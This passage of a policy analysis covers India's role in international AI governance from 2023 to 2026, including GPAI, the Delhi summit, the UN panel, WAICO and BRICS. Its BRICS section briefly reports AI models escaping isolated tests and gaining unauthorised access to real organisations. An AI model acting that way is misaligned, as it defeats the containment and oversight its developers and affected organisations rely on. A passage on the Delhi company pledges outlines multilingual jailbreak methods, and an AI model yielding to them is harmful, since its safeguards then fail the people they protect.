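Other groups of mostly wealthy democracies were writing AI rules during the same period. These groups admit members in quite different ways, and India is much closer to membership in some than in others.

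| Process | How a country gets in | India's status | What others decided without India |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Fixed membership; the host can invite guests | Not a member | Principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, 2023 |
| OECD | Existing members must agree unanimously | "Key partner", not a member | AI principles of 2019 and their 2024 update |
| Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | Members admit countries on the basis of shared values | Founding member and former chair | Little, as India sits on the council |
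| Council of Europe AI convention | Countries that negotiated it can sign; others need an invitation that all parties support | Took no part in the negotiations | A binding treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, 2024 |

The G7 matters most for frontier models. Its leaders started the Hiroshima process in May 2023 and published a voluntary code of conduct two days before the Bletchley summit. Under the code, developers should test advanced systems before release, look for vulnerabilities afterwards, report incidents and protect model weights. India's own guidelines are weakest on these subjects, and India had no part in drafting the code. Governments outside the G7 can support the finished texts through a "Friends Group" that Japan launched in 2024, but joining does not let them rewrite the code.

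India is not a member of the G7, and no change in its AI policy would make it one. It could apply to join the OECD, but had not done so by 2024, when Indonesia and Thailand began accession talks. Joining involves years of reviews of a country's laws and economic policies, and a government that values strategic autonomy might reasonably decide that a say over AI principles does not justify them. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* nevertheless recommend that India keep taking part in the OECD's work on AI, along with that of the G20 and the UN.

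India can help set limits on AI mainly through GPAI, a partnership of governments and experts that it helped found in 2020. According to Chaudhuri, India began chairing the group in November 2022. In *AI for All, Beyond the Global North*, Sharma and Ramann (2023) counted only four Global South members among GPAI's 29 and urged India to use the chair to speak for the others. They also warned that India had yet to take a position on AI governance and needed one before it could help write common rules.

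At GPAI's meeting in New Delhi in December 2023, ministers unanimously adopted a declaration that called for "equitable access to resources" for building competitive AI. People involved in the negotiations told Chaudhuri that they considered access to compute at least as important as safety, which they saw as still the main focus of Britain and the United States. This is the best evidence from these years that India influenced a text, because India held the chair, the wording matched what it wanted, and negotiators described the disagreement behind it. The evidence would be stronger if Chaudhuri had named the negotiators or shown an earlier draft.

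The declaration did not oblige anyone to supply chips. In July 2024, again in New Delhi, the members merged GPAI with the OECD's work on AI, and the OECD's staff now support the partnership. The merger gave GPAI stronger institutional backing and tied it more closely to principles that OECD members had written. India kept its seat and hosted the council in February 2026, with Singapore and South Korea as co-chairs. The members meet "on equal footing", according to the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). They welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members.

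The council's plans include live data on the world's compute capacity, which will show how unequal access is without changing it. The members also want more developers to use a voluntary system for reporting how they follow the G7's Hiroshima code. India can now help decide how companies report on the code, though not what the code contains.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, negotiated its treaty with eleven non-member countries. They included the United States, Japan, Mexico, Argentina and Peru, so a country did not have to be European or rich to take part. The treaty requires governments to assess AI's risks to human rights and provide remedies for people harmed by AI. It leaves them much freedom in how they apply the rules to private companies, and it excludes national defence. India lost little influence over frontier models by being absent from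 these talks, because the negotiators did not write detailed rules for testing them.

### India's degree of voice

On the five-level scale, India's voice was greatest in the G20, where it set the agenda and could have blocked the text. In GPAI it influenced the agenda and probably the text. At Paris it influenced the agenda jointly with France, though its effect on the wording is unproven. It had a seat at Bletchley and in the ministers' meeting at Seoul. It had no seat in the two leaders' sessions, the Hiroshima drafting, the OECD's decision-making council or the Council of Europe negotiations. As of July 2026, it also had no seat in the institutes' network.

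India's voice was strongest where governments discussed access and development, but it was missing from the smaller meetings where they worked out how to test models and what developers should report. That is a disadvantage for a country that wants a say over frontier models. Other countries were partly responsible, since the G7 would not have let India draft its code and the summit hosts appear not to have invited India to the leaders' sessions. But India did not seek OECD membership, and it had no safety institute ready when the network began. Its absence from the network is the easiest to remedy. India would need an institute with a clear legal status and its own tests to contribute. It could start with tests in the Indian languages that other members are less able to cover.

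## The 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth global AI summit, the first in a developing country. As host it could choose the subject, and it focused on how farmers, patients and students might benefit from using AI and how poorer countries might get the chips and data to build their own systems. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the resulting declaration, which does not contain the word "safety".

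### Themes, working groups and guests

The Indian government organized the summit around three themes, or sutras (People, Planet and Progress), and seven working groups, or chakras. More than 100 countries had taken part in the groups by early February, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Six groups worked on skills, social inclusion, science, energy-efficient AI, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Only the Safe and Trusted AI group focused mainly on preventing harm, through transparency, accountability and "shared safeguards for innovation". Eight days before the summit, the Press Information Bureau wrote that India "is establishing" its AI safety institute, the country's own testing body.

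The summit drew about 600,000 visitors and 22 heads of state or government, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also came. NBC News reported in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) that the American and Chinese leaders did not attend. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, led the American delegation. China was "all but absent" in a week that included its New Year holiday, Perrigo (2026) wrote in TIME, in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*. The crowds kept some delegates from reaching their own panels. The hall was more than half empty when the three company heads spoke, because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

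### How governments drafted the declaration

Governments settled the wording of the summit declaration before the speeches began. The best evidence is the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a paper that Council staff sent to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. It contains a "revised" draft with a blank list of signatories. The rest of the draft matches the final text except for a few spelling and grammar corrections.

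"Revised" implies at least one earlier version, but the public record does not show which governments asked for changes. The wording did change from "Safe and Trusted AI", the working group's name, to "Secure and Trusted AI", the heading of the matching section of the draft. Singh and colleagues also write that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared repository for testing AI systems. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose.

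The United States may have pressed India to play down safety, since in 2025 it had dropped the word from the name of its own institute. But Britain had done the same, and India's domestic guidelines already ranked innovation above restraint, so India may have needed little persuading.

### What governments agreed to

The official text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has one section for each working group. Most sections name something the group produced and give the endorsing governments' view of it.

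| Subject | Main product | What the governments did |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Took note of it |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, a library of AI projects that others can copy | Took note of it |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and guidance | Recognised its development |
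| Science | A network of research institutions | Took note of it |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience | Took note of it |
| Skills | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook | Took note of them |
| Efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI | Recognised that these "would guide us" |

In diplomatic language, to "take note of" a document is to acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it. The governments came closest to an obligation when they promised to "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, but they qualified even that with "while respecting national sovereignty". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. The governments set no deadlines, pledged no money and created no way of checking progress.

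This matters for India's main goal as well as for safety. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, told reporters that the idea of democratising AI resources had been "accepted by all" (The Week, 2026). That fairly describes the general aim, because the endorsers recognised the importance of affordable access. But only 25 countries and international organisations had endorsed the charter itself when Singh and colleagues wrote in April, and no country with a large stock of advanced chips promised in the declaration to share or sell any.

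On security, the governments recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They did not define security, which could mean protecting a model from theft, protecting the public from a model, or both. The words "safety", "risk" and "frontier" do not appear in the text.

### Who endorsed it

The final list of endorsers has 92 names: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, China, Russia and Britain are on it. News reports give lower totals because governments kept joining. *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (IANS, 2026) gives 88 endorsers on 21 February and 91 three days later. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89. One essay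 by Singh and colleagues gives too high a total because it counts 92 countries and then adds the two organisations.

This was the widest support for any text in the series, and it included the two governments that had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. But Pakistan, South Africa, Nigeria and Türkiye did not endorse the declaration. Only twelve African countries did, although India had presented the summit as the Global South's own.

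### What the companies promised

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Singh and colleagues report that thirteen companies signed. The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names eleven developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere from North America, and Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket from India. The companies made two voluntary pledges:

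- They will study how people actually use their AI systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit.
- They will improve how they test their systems in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that existing tests neglect.

The usage data is meant to help governments make policy on matters such as jobs, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Neither pledge limits frontier models, so a company could keep both and still release a model that helps people build weapons. Sixteen companies had signed a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in 2024. The Delhi pledges did not cancel these, but India did not use the summit to ask the companies about their progress on them.

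The language pledge has more to do with safety than its title suggests. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and a model's safeguards can weaken when users write in another language. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) An attacker can exploit this by translating a forbidden request into a language the developer neglected, mixing two languages in one prompt, or writing in an unusual script. An English-language test would not cover Hindi typed in Roman letters, which is how many Indians send messages.

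*A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the language pledge the first of its kind, though non-binding, and credits years of research and advocacy for it. If the companies test for dangerous abilities in Indian languages as well as translation quality, India will have contributed something to frontier safety that the Bletchley and Seoul summits did not secure.

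### What has happened since

Companies have published usage data, though it is hard to give the summit much credit. Anthropic's *India Country Brief* (2026) appeared on 16 February, three days before the announcement, and used data from an index the company already ran. India accounted for 5.8% of all use of Anthropic's Claude chatbot, second only to the United States, according to the brief. In March the company published another edition, in which India ranked 98th of 116 countries on use relative to population, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026). In April OpenAI released its first report on the gap between advanced and ordinary users in India, which showed that adoption was concentrated in the big cities (Business Today, 2026). The companies promised this kind of information, and it could help an Indian ministry decide where to spend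 money on training.

There is less evidence of progress on the language pledge. Anthropic announced during the summit that it would work with three Indian organisations on locally relevant tests. In July, however, a Frontier Model Forum brief found that multilingual testing "remains limited". Most benchmarks covered between ten and twenty languages, and the tests for weapons and advanced cyber risks were especially concentrated in English. The brief describes how developers could improve, such as by having native speakers with technical training write the tests instead of translating English ones, but it does not report that any signatory has done so. The Forum considers government safety institutes "natural partners" for this work.

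The signatories are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* (2025), the next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026. India thus relies on a G7-designed system to check whether companies kept the promises they made in Delhi.

The Global AI Impact Commons, one of the governments' own projects, was running by April. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with similar legal systems. Singh and colleagues, whose institution contributed to the Commons, warn that it will become an unreliable archive without permanent funding and staff to check entries. They also suggest adding projects that failed.

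### Severe risks in Bletchley and in Delhi

The Bletchley and Delhi texts are both short and both non-binding, so it is easy to set their passages side by side.

| Subject | Bletchley, November 2023 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The worst outcome | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | No equivalent |
| Source of the danger | Misuse, or "unintended issues of control", in frontier models | No equivalent |
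| Need to understand it | Understanding the risks is "especially urgent" | Understanding "potential security aspects" "remains important" |
| Developers' duty | A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | "industry-led voluntary measures" |
| Openness about dangerous abilities | Encouragement to be transparent about plans to measure, monitor and mitigate them | No equivalent |
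| National policy | "risk-based policies" | "policy frameworks that enable innovation" |
| Joint research | A network for research on frontier AI safety | A network for the use of AI in science |
| Developing countries | One sentence on capacity-building and the digital divide | The main subject of the text |

The most revealing difference in the table concerns developers' duties. At Bletchley, governments said that companies building unusually powerful systems owed the public more care than other companies did. In Delhi, they did not distinguish between a company training a frontier model and one selling a crop-advice app.

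As the last row shows, developing countries gained sections in the Delhi text on connectivity, skills, research infrastructure and energy use. A health minister in Kenya or Nepal is more likely to face these issues this year.

Other governments also moved away from severe risks. Singh and colleagues counted references to AI safety in the four summit declarations and found fifteen at Bletchley, fourteen at Seoul, six in Paris and none in Delhi. Counting words is a crude method, but it shows that the decline began before India hosted a summit, although India co-chaired the one in Paris. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the Delhi text. Britain and other governments that had warned of catastrophe in 2023 accepted a text that did not mention it.

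The omission is odd given what guests said in Delhi. According to Perrigo, Sam Altman of OpenAI said there that early forms of superintelligence might be "only a couple of years away", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years.

### Did India widen the debate or weaken it?

Supporters of the summit think India corrected an imbalance. Singh and colleagues argue that it showed the global conversation need not be "defined exclusively by frontier model developers", and that development is a legitimate starting point for cooperation and need not wait until safety is settled. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked India's choice of slogan, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used it.

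The documents support the claim that India widened the debate, but they give much weaker support to The Asia Group's claim of a "rare global consensus on AI governance". On 20 February Kratsios said in Delhi that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". The next day, the United States was among the declaration's endorsers. The two positions were compatible because the declaration places no obligations on the United States. The Asia Group itself observes that the non-binding format made it easier for different countries to join. India showed some diplomatic skill in writing a text that no country needed to refuse, but the long list of endorsers does not show that the United States and China agree on how to govern AI.

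Critics make the harsher charge that India traded limits on AI for adoption and investment. Perrigo wrote that the event was as much a trade fair as a diplomatic meeting. Investment announcements did exceed $200 billion, but the two largest came from Indian groups, with Reliance announcing $110 billion over seven years and Adani $100 billion by 2035. Microsoft repeated an earlier promise of $50 billion for the Global South, and Google repeated one of $15 billion for a data hub. India cannot have accepted a mild declaration in exchange for these investments, because the Indian companies were spending at home and the foreign ones had already pledged their money.

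India's dealings with Washington offer better evidence of a bargain. When India joined the Pax Silica supply-chain group, it also announced an AI partnership with the United States in which, according to The Asia Group, both sides pledged rules that put growth ahead of restriction. In return, India could expect closer cooperation on chips, energy and AI models. India therefore gave the United States a more direct assurance about light regulation than it gave anyone about safety that week, though this does not prove that it dropped safety from the declaration to please Washington.

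The complaint about civil society is partly right. The summit was open to the public on its first days, which is unusual for a diplomatic summit, and researchers who had campaigned for multilingual testing won a pledge on it. But being able to attend did not mean having access to the draft. The EU paper went to government delegations, and the final declaration refers to a "multistakeholder" approach without naming civil society, which the Bletchley governments did name. Company heads had a roundtable with Prime Minister Modi. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told Perrigo after the speeches that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations, power infrastructure, and impact on artists". The working groups did discuss retraining and energy use, but the declaration does not mention artists.

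The summit produced nothing enforceable, but neither did Bletchley, Seoul or Paris. Delhi also left no work on severe risks to be finished afterwards, whereas Bletchley was followed by the scientific report and Seoul by the thresholds. The only clear deadline from the week applies to the companies.

### How far India's influence went

India had as much influence on the agenda as a host can have. It picked the themes, ran the working groups and used the groups' titles as headings in the declaration. It probably had a large influence on the text too. The preamble opens with a Sanskrit motto and the structure follows India's own plan, and another government is unlikely to have proposed either. The evidence of India's influence is stronger for this summit than for the one in Paris.

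On limits for frontier models, India had this influence and did not use it. American opposition meant that a declaration open to everyone could not include strong language on testing or thresholds, but it does not explain why there was no separate text for fewer countries to sign. India had already put its ideas on access into a charter with fewer endorsers. It could have offered a second charter on testing, perhaps with a request that developers share results with the countries where they release a model. Several European governments would have had reason to sign, and India would have begun to address its own complaint that others write the rules.

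The companies' usage findings are due by the 2027 summit in Geneva. In an essay in Singh and colleagues' collection, Tejas Bharadwaj suggests that Switzerland could explore setting up an international laboratory, modelled on the physics centre CERN, to audit AI models for countries that cannot afford to do it themselves. That would serve India's interest in access and fill the gap that the Delhi summit left on testing. Another essay in the collection predicts that the development focus will be "difficult to walk back", though Switzerland will have as much control over the programme as India had.

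## The United Nations, BRICS and China's new AI organisation

Developing countries cast most of the votes at the United Nations and make up most of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. They also make up nearly all the founding members of WAICO, China's new AI organisation. Countries without frontier developers could set limits on AI in these forums if numbers were enough, but none of the three bodies has yet agreed on a limit for frontier models. In 2026 India sent a minister to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, chaired BRICS and stayed out of WAICO.

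### The UN's scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a single resolution. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it at the Dialogue.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts in a personal capacity | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society |
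| What comes out | One summary report a year, with thematic briefs | A summary that two co-chairs draft |
| What it cannot do | Prescribe policy or make developers share information | Adopt rules or discuss military AI |
| How long it lasts | Members serve three years, from February 2026 | One more session, in May 2027, unless the Assembly extends it |

The UN General Assembly asked the experts to analyse existing research. It gave them no power to test models, so they rely on what developers or safety institutes choose to tell them about unreleased models. The experts must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation.

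The UN's science panel on AI has no power to impose rules, yet the United States and Paraguay voted against its list of members in February 2026. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate", according to Inquirer's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The vote suggests that the United States would also oppose a UN proposal for binding rules, and most of the companies that such rules would restrain are American.

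Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind India's AI guidelines, is the only Indian among the panel's 40 members, according to UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel*. The United States and China have two members each, while Pakistan and Saint Kitts and Nevis have one each, like India. No government has a seat on the panel, and Ravindran does not speak for India's, so India's influence there is at most indirect.

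The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also attributed the gap between rich and poor countries to their unequal ability to influence how AI develops, as well as to unequal access. India makes a similar complaint. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. That choice is defensible for scientists, but it leaves governments to turn the findings into rules, and the Dialogue is a weak forum for doing so.

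### India's statement in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* put total attendance at over 3,000, including more than 60 ministers. The United States sent a White House science adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

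Speaking for India, Kirti Vardhan Singh named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of responsible governance, but said that developing countries must first close their capacity gaps. He called the UN the appropriate platform for reaching consensus on AI and offered India's domestic guidelines as an example of inclusive growth "without stifling innovation". ANI's *India Urges Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Global Dialogue in Geneva* (2026) quotes much of the speech. Neither ANI nor IANS reported any proposal from Singh on testing, capability thresholds or incident reporting.

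Singh also told the meeting that the Dialogue was "not merely a forum; it is a deciding forum". Under its mandate it is only a forum, and the governments in Geneva took no decisions about AI models. If he meant that it should have the power to decide, he was asking for a change that the United States would almost certainly oppose.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was more specific about frontier models. According to a speaker at the next day's session, whose remarks appear in a UN transcript, he asked for common baselines for these models and common ways to verify that developers meet them. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists his four priorities as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

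The co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Governments and companies must consider human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
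- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Singh could have put his name to all four, but so could most other governments. Guterres's baselines for frontier systems are not among them.

Opinions of the Dialogue differ. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see it as a rare opportunity while other routes to cooperation are closing. Tanner and colleagues report on a private discussion among experts later in July. Some thought Geneva had given Global South governments their first real chance to shape AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The group doubted that the UN would achieve much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on particular problems.

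India took part in the Geneva Dialogue, but it has not been shown to have influenced the text. It may have a better chance in 2027. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, who will chair the next Dialogue, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Governments will therefore be able to negotiate the wording, whereas in Geneva the co-chairs drafted the summary themselves. India could ask, for example, that developers report serious incidents to every country where people use the model. The result would not be binding, but India's specific request would be on the record and other governments would have to respond to it.

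### What China set up in Shanghai

Nine days after Singh's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement founding WAICO. China had prepared for this over several years. In 2023 it published an initiative on AI governance, and in 2024 a plan to train and equip developing countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation, along with a thirteen-point action plan described in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment.

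Under its founding agreement, WAICO is meant to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" and to promote international cooperation on governing it (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). It has a council and a secretariat. Its remit covers capacity-building, technical standards, open-source AI, coordination with the UN, and interoperability (getting different systems to work together). China also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. The offer is useful but small, since it amounts to 1,000 places a year for a very large number of countries.

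*Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) names most of the founders. Ten are African and twelve are Asian, including Pakistan and Indonesia. Russia and Brazil also signed, but no major Western economy joined. Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

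The organisation has yet to show that it can do much. R. P. S. Bhadauria, a retired Indian major general at the think tank CLAWS, considers its immediate powers modest. He cites a Nature article by Elizabeth Gibney, who judged the organisation unlikely to govern the industry in any enforceable way. Some of the experts Tanner and colleagues heard from called it more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments. They also said, wrongly, that it had few African participants; more than a third of the founders are African.

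### Why India did not join

India sent a delegation to the Shanghai conference, led by a joint secretary (a senior civil servant below ministerial rank), but did not sign. *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published in India's World, points out that this made India the only founding member of BRICS outside the organisation. Egypt, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, which joined BRICS later, are not among the new organisation's founders either.

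The closest thing to an official explanation predates WAICO by a year. Before the 2025 summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and political group that includes China, Russia and India, unnamed Indian officials told the Economic Times that India might welcome China's proposal for a global AI body in a joint declaration without joining the body. One promised a "calibrated" response. Another said India could press for international norms without becoming a member, according to Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body*. These remarks explain India's tactics more than its reasons, and officials may have had other considerations by July 2026.

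Singh's statement that the UN is the appropriate platform suggests one possible reason of principle. In a 2025 statement, the leaders of India and the other BRICS countries had also asked for AI governance with the UN "at its core" and warned that a proliferation of initiatives could worsen existing inequalities. China endorsed that statement too, and founded another initiative a year later. But Singh did not mention WAICO in the reported parts of his speech, and India belongs to several AI groups outside the UN.

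Analysts have offered other explanations. India's World attributes the decision to concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between the two countries. Manoj P V of CPPR, an Indian think tank, suggested in The Week that security concerns and India's alignments might be responsible. Both explanations are plausible, since India has a disputed border with China and had already joined Pax Silica. But joining the American group does not rule out joining the Chinese one. Kazakhstan belongs to both, and an Indonesian minister said the two were "not necessarily at odds".

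Manoj P V's warning that India risks isolation is most convincing on technical standards. China launched WAICO alongside an initiative on how AI agents from different companies should trust and communicate with each other. If the organisation adopts such standards, Indian companies that build on Chinese models may have to follow them. India's World adds that Beijing plans to expand WAICO through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. India is a member of both, so its diplomats will keep encountering the organisation's proposals there. India would also have had the most bargaining power before the signing, when China wanted prominent founders and the agreement could still be changed.

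China would have gained a lot from India's signature. WAICO claims to speak for the Global South, and that claim would be harder to dispute if the world's most populous democracy were a member. Arindrajit Basu of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in India's World, says China hopes to win support there for a "state-centric" vision of technology. By joining, India might have endorsed that vision in return for one vote in a Shanghai-based organisation. Drishti IAS, which coaches candidates for India's civil service exams, summed up the cautious position as "engage without endorsing".

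For now, waiting looks like the better choice for India. WAICO has not set any rules for frontier models that India could have improved as a member. Membership also remains open, as a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson invited more countries to join on 26 October, according to People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). India would have more to lose by staying out once the council begins to adopt standards.

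India therefore has no seat in WAICO, by its own choice. The organisation could affect frontier models only if China used it to accept limits on Chinese developers, and even then those limits would not apply to American companies.

### The BRICS declaration

India could not keep its distance from BRICS in 2026 because it chaired the group. Its officials hosted more than 400 meetings in thirty cities before the leaders met in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (El Ciudadano, 2026) commits the members to work by consensus, so India, like China or Russia, could have blocked a passage on AI that it disliked.

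The BRICS leaders recognised that AI presents "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development (Zhang, 2026, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*). According to Mithun MK's opinion article in The Pioneer, *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026), they also asked for access, safety, security and international cooperation, particularly for the Global South, and promised training in digital skills. Mithun MK found that they acknowledged AI's risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development. In a more general passage of the declaration, the leaders called for "greater and more meaningful participation" by developing countries in global decisions.

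If MK's summary is accurate, the BRICS leaders went slightly further on safety than the declaration from the AI summit India hosted in February, which mentions neither safety nor risk. This may be partly because the United States, which endorsed the February declaration, is not a member of BRICS. Several AI systems also escaped from their tests during the summer, and that alone could have made governments more willing to mention safety.

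As chair, India could influence the agenda, and the consensus rule let it block agreement. It probably also influenced the text, though the AI language was not distinctively Indian. In May, BRICS foreign ministers, also meeting in New Delhi, had already written about AI's opportunities and wider access to AI resources, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The leaders' 2025 statement, issued when Brazil was chair, had likewise emphasised capacity-building.

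BRICS cannot enforce a limit on AI. China is its only member with companies near the frontier of AI, so the group could at most obtain a promise from Beijing. Such a promise would be worth having, and few other forums give India a say in a text that China must also accept.

### Xi's offer of open models

At the summit, Xi Jinping proposed that BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI and large language models, MK reports. Chinese companies already release many models with open weights, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. These models are far cheaper to use than the leading American ones. India's World cites industry executives who say the Chinese models can cut deployment costs by a factor of ten. It also reports that some Indian startups begin development on an American model and then switch to a Chinese one.

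The proposal also addresses India's fear of losing access. Indian users can keep a model they have downloaded, whereas a foreign company can close an online service to them overnight. But India would still depend on China for the next version. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns about dependence on foreign technology, "whether American or Chinese". His colleague Basu Chandola says China's policy is to let its capabilities spread while keeping tight control over content and data at home.

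Open models make some guardrails harder to apply. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the weights are public, and people with modest technical skill can remove many of the built-in safeguards. India could accept cooperation on open models and still ask developers to test the most capable ones for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. That would be a sensible condition for a country that wants access, and India would do better to raise it with China than with the United States, whose leading companies mostly keep their weights private.

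### Should India have backed a slowdown?

Around the time of the summit, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. According to MK, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. They could point to recent failures. In July OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

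MK argues that India had "the right stage" to take up this call but failed to do so. He wants India to propose a temporary slowdown that outsiders can verify. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, with access to their training systems and incident reports. Governments would agree in advance which capability levels would trigger more testing or a temporary halt, and set a date to review the arrangement. India would negotiate this with the United States, China and other frontier states.

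He also sees the main danger for India, which is that a pause could "freeze the existing hierarchy" and let American and Chinese companies keep their lead, so he would combine a pause with wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in local languages.

Whether a pause would freeze the hierarchy depends on what it stops. If governments halted only the training of models more capable than today's best, developers further behind, including India's, would be well below the limit. They could keep working, and the gap would narrow. If governments instead restricted chips or licensed every large training run, the hierarchy would freeze, because newcomers would find it hardest to get permission. It could also persist if the leading companies stopped releasing models but kept using stronger ones internally. The objection is therefore a good reason for India to help design a slowdown rather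 than ignore the subject.

It is less clear that the BRICS declaration was the place to start. Officials negotiate such texts over months, and every member would have had to accept a passage on slowing down, including China, whose president had come to promote the spread of large models. A pacing agreement would also need the consent of the United States and China, which opened their own talks on AI that month. As host, Prime Minister Narendra Modi could still have raised the matter in his own name without anyone's consent. MK criticises his government for never publicly arguing that some technical progress may need to slow, which is harder to answer than the criticism about the declaration.

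Such a speech would have been hard to reconcile with India's domestic guidelines, which put innovation before restraint. It would also have had limited influence, because India has no frontier AI company of its own to hold back. India could instead use its market, which is the second largest for Anthropic's Claude after the United States. If it asked companies to accept outside evaluators as a condition of selling their most capable models there, they would have a commercial reason to agree.

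## The June 2026 loss of access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. India had no part in the decision, although it was one of Anthropic's largest markets and had joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, four months earlier. Foreign governments had little reason to expect a binding restriction, because the US executive order on frontier models had stated ten days before the ban that it created no licensing requirement.

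### India's search for access before the ban

Indian companies and officials had been asking for one of Anthropic's models since the spring. In April the company gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos, to about 50 organisations under Project Glasswing. Mythos is unusually good at finding software flaws, and the programme was meant to let defenders repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) lists no Indian organisations among the launch partners.

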